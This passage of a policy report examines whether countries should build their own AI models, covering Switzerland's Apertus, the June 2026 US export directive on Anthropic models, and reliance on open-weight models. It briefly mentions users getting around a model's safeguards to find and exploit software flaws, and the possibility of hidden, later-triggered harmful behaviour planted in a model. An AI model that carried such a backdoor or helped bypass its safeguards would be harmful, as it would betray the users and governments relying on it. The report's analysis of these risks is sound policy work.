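The team also tried to stop Apertus from reproducing its training text word for word. A model normally learns to predict every token in a text. The team used a method called Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens during training and chooses them by a calculation on the 50 tokens before each one. A repeated passage therefore has the same gaps every time, so the model is never trained to predict all of it.

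To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues put passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times each. They then gave Apertus the opening of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. On average, the overlap was no greater than for passages it had never seen. But Apertus reproduced 22 of 10,672 passages largely word for word, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different formatting. A single extra line break changes which tokens training skips, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

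AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries of training data that developers publish under the EU's AI Act. It gave Apertus 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness, the highest marks among the early summaries it assessed.

This openness has attracted users who need to know what data a model was trained on. AI Singapore chose Apertus as a base for one version of its Southeast Asian language model for that reason. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives two more examples of users, a system for building medical models and the Basel news site Bajour, whose reporters use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. By its first anniversary, Apertus had passed 4 million downloads. Oleg Lavrovsky, who manages its user community, knew of at least 70 organisations or projects running it, which is a better guide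 to real use than the download count.

### Apertus 1.5 and the next version

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The team made it by training the existing models further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one. By the six-operations rule, this took about 8 × 10^23 operations, which adds 12 per cent to the compute of the original run. In the ten months between the two releases, a developer whose training compute grew fourfold a year would have tripled that compute.

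*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless reports better results on nearly every benchmark. The new version was trained with reinforcement learning and can reason before it answers, which raises the smaller model's maths scores by up to 20 points. It also accepts text four times as long, as well as images and sound. Among fully open models of its size, the 8-billion-parameter version leads on knowledge, following instructions and culture. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones, and Artificialy finds that Apertus does so when it has to carry out a series of actions by itself.

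Apertus 1.5 might not qualify as built "from scratch" by the South Korean ministry's standard, though Apertus 1.0 would. To handle images, Apertus 1.5 uses a separate program that turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes, which the language model processes like words. This let the team keep its text-training software almost unchanged. But the program came already trained from Emu3.5, a model by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud over similar components.

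Collecting the images also showed a drawback of using a shared public machine. Downloading them meant contacting huge numbers of websites, some on security blocklists. Repeated attempts could have led other networks to block Alps's internet address, which would have cut off scientists who had nothing to do with Apertus.

Apertus 2.0, which focuses on programming, maths and agents, is already being trained on thousands of Alps's chips and is due in early 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Its co-leader Imanol Schlag says it will be the largest model that Switzerland can train on its own machines. The team now also gets conversations, which it lacked before, from users of the Swiss company Proton's chatbot who agree to share them anonymously.

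Frontier training compute is growing fourfold a year, and Apertus 2.0 is due about 18 months after the first version, so it would need about eight times as much compute to keep up. At the first version's efficiency, that would take 48 million chip-hours, or the whole Alps supercomputer for six months. Alps also serves the rest of Swiss science, so Apertus 2.0 will probably get much less than that and will have to make up the difference with better methods.

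## Whether lagging countries should try to match the leaders

Like Apertus, most public programmes probably lack the computing power to avoid falling further behind the frontier. Their governments could spend far more, alone or together, or stop trying to match the leaders and use other countries' models. The second option is much cheaper, so the case for spending more depends on how reliable the foreign supply is and how much a country loses by being a few months behind.

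### Buying access, and the June 2026 export directive

A government that buys access to a frontier model avoids both the lag and the cost of training its own. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, recommends this for most countries, along with enough domestic computing power to keep services such as health care running if foreign suppliers fail. The paper predicts that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI they can already get.

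The obvious objection is that a foreign government can cut off the supply, as the United States did in June 2026. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its two newest models. Mythos 5 was available only to selected customers because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with those abilities blocked. The letter, quoted in the Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreigner anywhere, or face criminal and civil penalties. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night but kept its older models running.

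Lutnick gave no reason for the order. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* cites reports that an American company had warned officials that users could get around the safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that one narrow loophole didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The United States had long restricted chip exports, but this was the first time it had treated a foreigner's use of a running model as an export.

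On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned abroad the next day with tighter safeguards, after the public had been without it for nearly three weeks.

This was a mild test of dependence. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), so few customers could have come to rely on it, and a rival model was almost as good. But the government gave no notice, published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to use the power again. They cite reports that other leading developers have since let Washington approve the customers for their most advanced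 systems.

### Making access harder to withdraw

Woodward and Rogoyski advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, to keep an open-weight model on domestic machines, and to practise switching to it. The costs are modest by the standards of AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for the machines, a few million for each model adapted to local needs, and tens of millions a year for testing models and training staff.

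Governments can also negotiate for guarantees, such as advance notice and exemptions for allies. These may come with conditions, as when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. Governments may also doubt the guarantees they receive. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system despite being an American ally.

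Another option is to specialise in something the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes memory chips. Song and colleagues argue that a country that is indispensable in one part of the supply chain gains influence over the rest. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay by a former member of the British government's AI taskforce, argues, however, that threatening to withhold chipmaking machines works only if the country can endure American retaliation, which may extend to trade or defence. The June directive supports this view, since Europe's control over the supply of chipmaking machines didn't prevent it, but it isn't a full test because no ally had threatened to withhold them.

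Specialising can still pay off commercially. Chatham House finds that most middle powers (sizeable economies that don't host a leading developer) already concentrate on areas such as health care or local languages. This gives them expertise and useful products, but not a substitute for a general-purpose model if they lose access to one.

### Building on open-weight models

Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but a government that adapts one starts with that model's lag and adds the time the adaptation takes. If the best open-weight model is 6 months behind the frontier and a ministry needs 4 months to adapt and test it, the ministry's version is 10 months behind when it enters service. If the ministry replaces it once a year, the lag reaches 22 months before each replacement and averages 16. Replacing it every 6 months lowers the average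 to 13. Adapting models quickly and often can therefore matter as much as choosing the best one.

Very few companies supply the open models that national projects build on. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counted the models used by 23 national projects that disclosed their base models. Some projects used more than one. Of 36 uses, Meta's Llama accounted for 14, models from France's Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. Two of those suppliers have become less open. Meta withheld the weights of its newer Muse Spark model, partly because of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, and Alibaba kept the weights of two recent Qwen models private.

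If all open-weight releases stopped, a country would keep its existing models, but they would fall another month behind the frontier every month. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expected security agencies to press for this once open-weight models became dangerous enough. It hasn't happened, and the best open-weight model was still only about three months behind in early December. Other companies have replaced Meta and Alibaba as the source of the best open-weight models, though most of these companies are Chinese.

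Dependence on China is a problem for the most sensitive uses. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model, to be triggered later, and that no one can reliably detect this. American policy could also restrict access. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published a joint defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for the opposite. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them. A government that uses an open-weight model through a foreign cloud service can lose access as easily as it could with a closed model.

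### Training a frontier model alone

The best historical argument for trying to match the leaders comes from South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building a large steel mill. The country had almost no iron ore and little domestic demand, and the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel, was in neighbouring Japan. The government built the mill anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling its operator, POSCO, the most efficient steelmaker in the world, and by 1985 POSCO's costs were below Nippon Steel's.

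*Against Comparative Advantage* uses this history to make an infant-industry argument. A new industry looks uncompetitive because it hasn't had the chance to learn, so a state can create an advantage by supporting it for long enough. Countries that dismiss their own AI industries may be repeating the World Bank's mistake.

But one success doesn't show how often such bets fail, and the frontier advances much faster in AI. POSCO had about 12 years to catch up. The effective compute of frontier AI grows about 24-fold a year, so a newcomer that takes even two years to match today's leaders will find them far ahead again. South Korea's 95 per cent target ran into this problem within 14 months.

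Matching the leaders also costs more every year. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion and a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. Britain has strong universities and one of the better-funded programmes, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability.

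*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the steel argument but recommends a smaller goal than competing at the frontier. It proposes state-backed laboratories that would try to improve on the best open-weight models, to give a country a fallback and more bargaining power with American suppliers. The infant-industry argument is more convincing for this goal, because the team and its know-how would still be useful if the model never caught up. They would be most valuable if open-weight releases stopped.

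### Pooling resources

Countries that cannot afford to develop frontier AI alone might manage it together. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea merge their efforts into one public company, modelled on Airbus, the European consortium that broke into a market dominated by Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. The company would train large base models and sell access to them, while national partners would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres.

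With existing resources, such a pool would amount to a small share of frontier spending. The European Union's investment in computing infrastructure, South Korea's frontier programme and India's AI strategy together come to about 6 per cent of the sum planned for OpenAI's Stargate. According to Abecassis and colleagues' figures for October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the United States' 1,079,000. Their source covers only part of the world's chips, so the ratio is more reliable than the counts.

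Planned machines would raise the share. Five of the EU's gigafactories would have about two-thirds of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By the lag formula, a single developer using all five at that time would have been about 5 months behind, if methods reached it six months late. But if the sites open at the end of 2027 and OpenAI's capacity quadruples every year until then, the lag will be 12 to 15 months, depending on how new the chips are.

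Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about the cost. They expect the leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. Their projection uses the average growth rate since 2016. At the faster rate since 2020, the run would cost about $21 billion. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and Abecassis and colleagues hope to recruit from this group. Some of them already work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

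Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, tried to put a price on a serious attempt. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, imagines a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia spending about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
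| Energy | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |

These are rough guesses, as Leicht admits, and the largest may be too low. The budget would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, or roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI would have that many by the end of 2026 if its capacity quadrupled this year. Leicht thinks the coalition could release a frontier model within about two years of starting, but expects that "in the real world, none of this will happen".

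### What coordination costs

Combining five equal machines instead of using one shortens the lag by about six months, according to the lag formula. Delays can easily cancel that gain, because the leaders' computing power keeps growing while the partners negotiate, and every year without new machines adds about five months to the lag.

European projects have often been slow. Tan and colleagues mention Gaia-X, a cloud-computing project that politics made commercially inefficient, and Galileo, a satellite system that budget disputes delayed for years. Tan and colleagues would start with two to four laboratories, avoid fixed national quotas and agree in advance how to close the company if it failed. Ten people would build the first product cheaply in three months, on top of existing open models. This would test whether the partners can work together but provide little evidence that they could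 train a frontier model.

Airbus could give each country a part of the aircraft to build, such as the wings or the tail, but a training run is harder to divide. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core sites because concentrated computing power still works better. Most members would therefore pay for machines in another country. Aircraft designs also sell for decades, whereas an AI model now rarely holds the top score for more than a few months. A consortium would have to keep paying for new models long after its first success.

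Leicht adds that the United States could break up the coalition by offering individual members better terms, or by refusing to sell it chips. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold European chipmaking machines in return, but calls this highly risky.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes avoiding the confrontation by putting the United States in charge. The US government, its allies and the leading companies would start with a joint pilot project, expand it if it works, and eventually move all frontier training to shared, heavily guarded sites. Allies would join to get access to advanced chips. The group would then have most of the world's computing power, and its members would not lag behind the frontier.

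But they would still depend on the United States. A treaty might make their access more secure than a contract with Anthropic would, but Belfield wrote before the United States cut its allies off from a model without consulting them. The plan also assumes that progress depends mainly on larger training runs, and Belfield acknowledges that major algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for it. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fairly little compute is some evidence against that assumption.

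### How much the newest months are worth

These positions differ most over how much a country loses by using a model that is, say, six months old. Open-weight models and a few domestic data centres are enough if the loss is small, but even $500 billion might be worth spending if it is large.

Leicht argues that a national model a few months behind the frontier is a poor investment either way. If the United States keeps its best models to itself and those models decide wars and markets, a second-best model won't help. If it sells them freely, buying them is better than building a weaker one. This leaves out the cases in between, such as June 2026, where access fails for a few weeks or only for some customers. In those cases, a model six months behind is far better than none.

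Cybersecurity provides the best evidence that a few months can matter. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. No open-weight model came close to it at building complete attacks until GLM-5.3 in August, so organisations with access to the best closed models had a tool unavailable to anyone else for about four months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found rapid progress, over a longer period. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader would complete a little over half as many steps.

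Security may depend less on the newest models than these results suggest. The AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. They think that a country with little money would gain more security by fixing these than by training a model. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding what to patch first, doesn't require a frontier model. Countries also get some benefit from other people's access to frontier models, because a flaw that an American company finds and fixes in a web browser is fixed for everyone who installs the update. They don't get this benefit for software that only they use, such as a national tax system or the controls of a power grid.

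Outside security, the value of having the newest models instead of ones a few months older depends on whether a rival can exploit a small advantage. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for frontier access in industries where a slight lead grows quickly, and argues that older models are adequate for much other work.

The newest models may matter most in AI research. In a June 2026 interview with Leicht, Reed summarises Leicht's view that the gap between countries will compound because the leaders use their newest models to build the next ones. METR estimates that AI makes Anthropic progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it otherwise would, which gives this argument some support. But the argument applies mainly to countries that want to build frontier models. A country that only wants to use them also gets the results of the faster research, for as long as the leaders are willing to sell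 it access.
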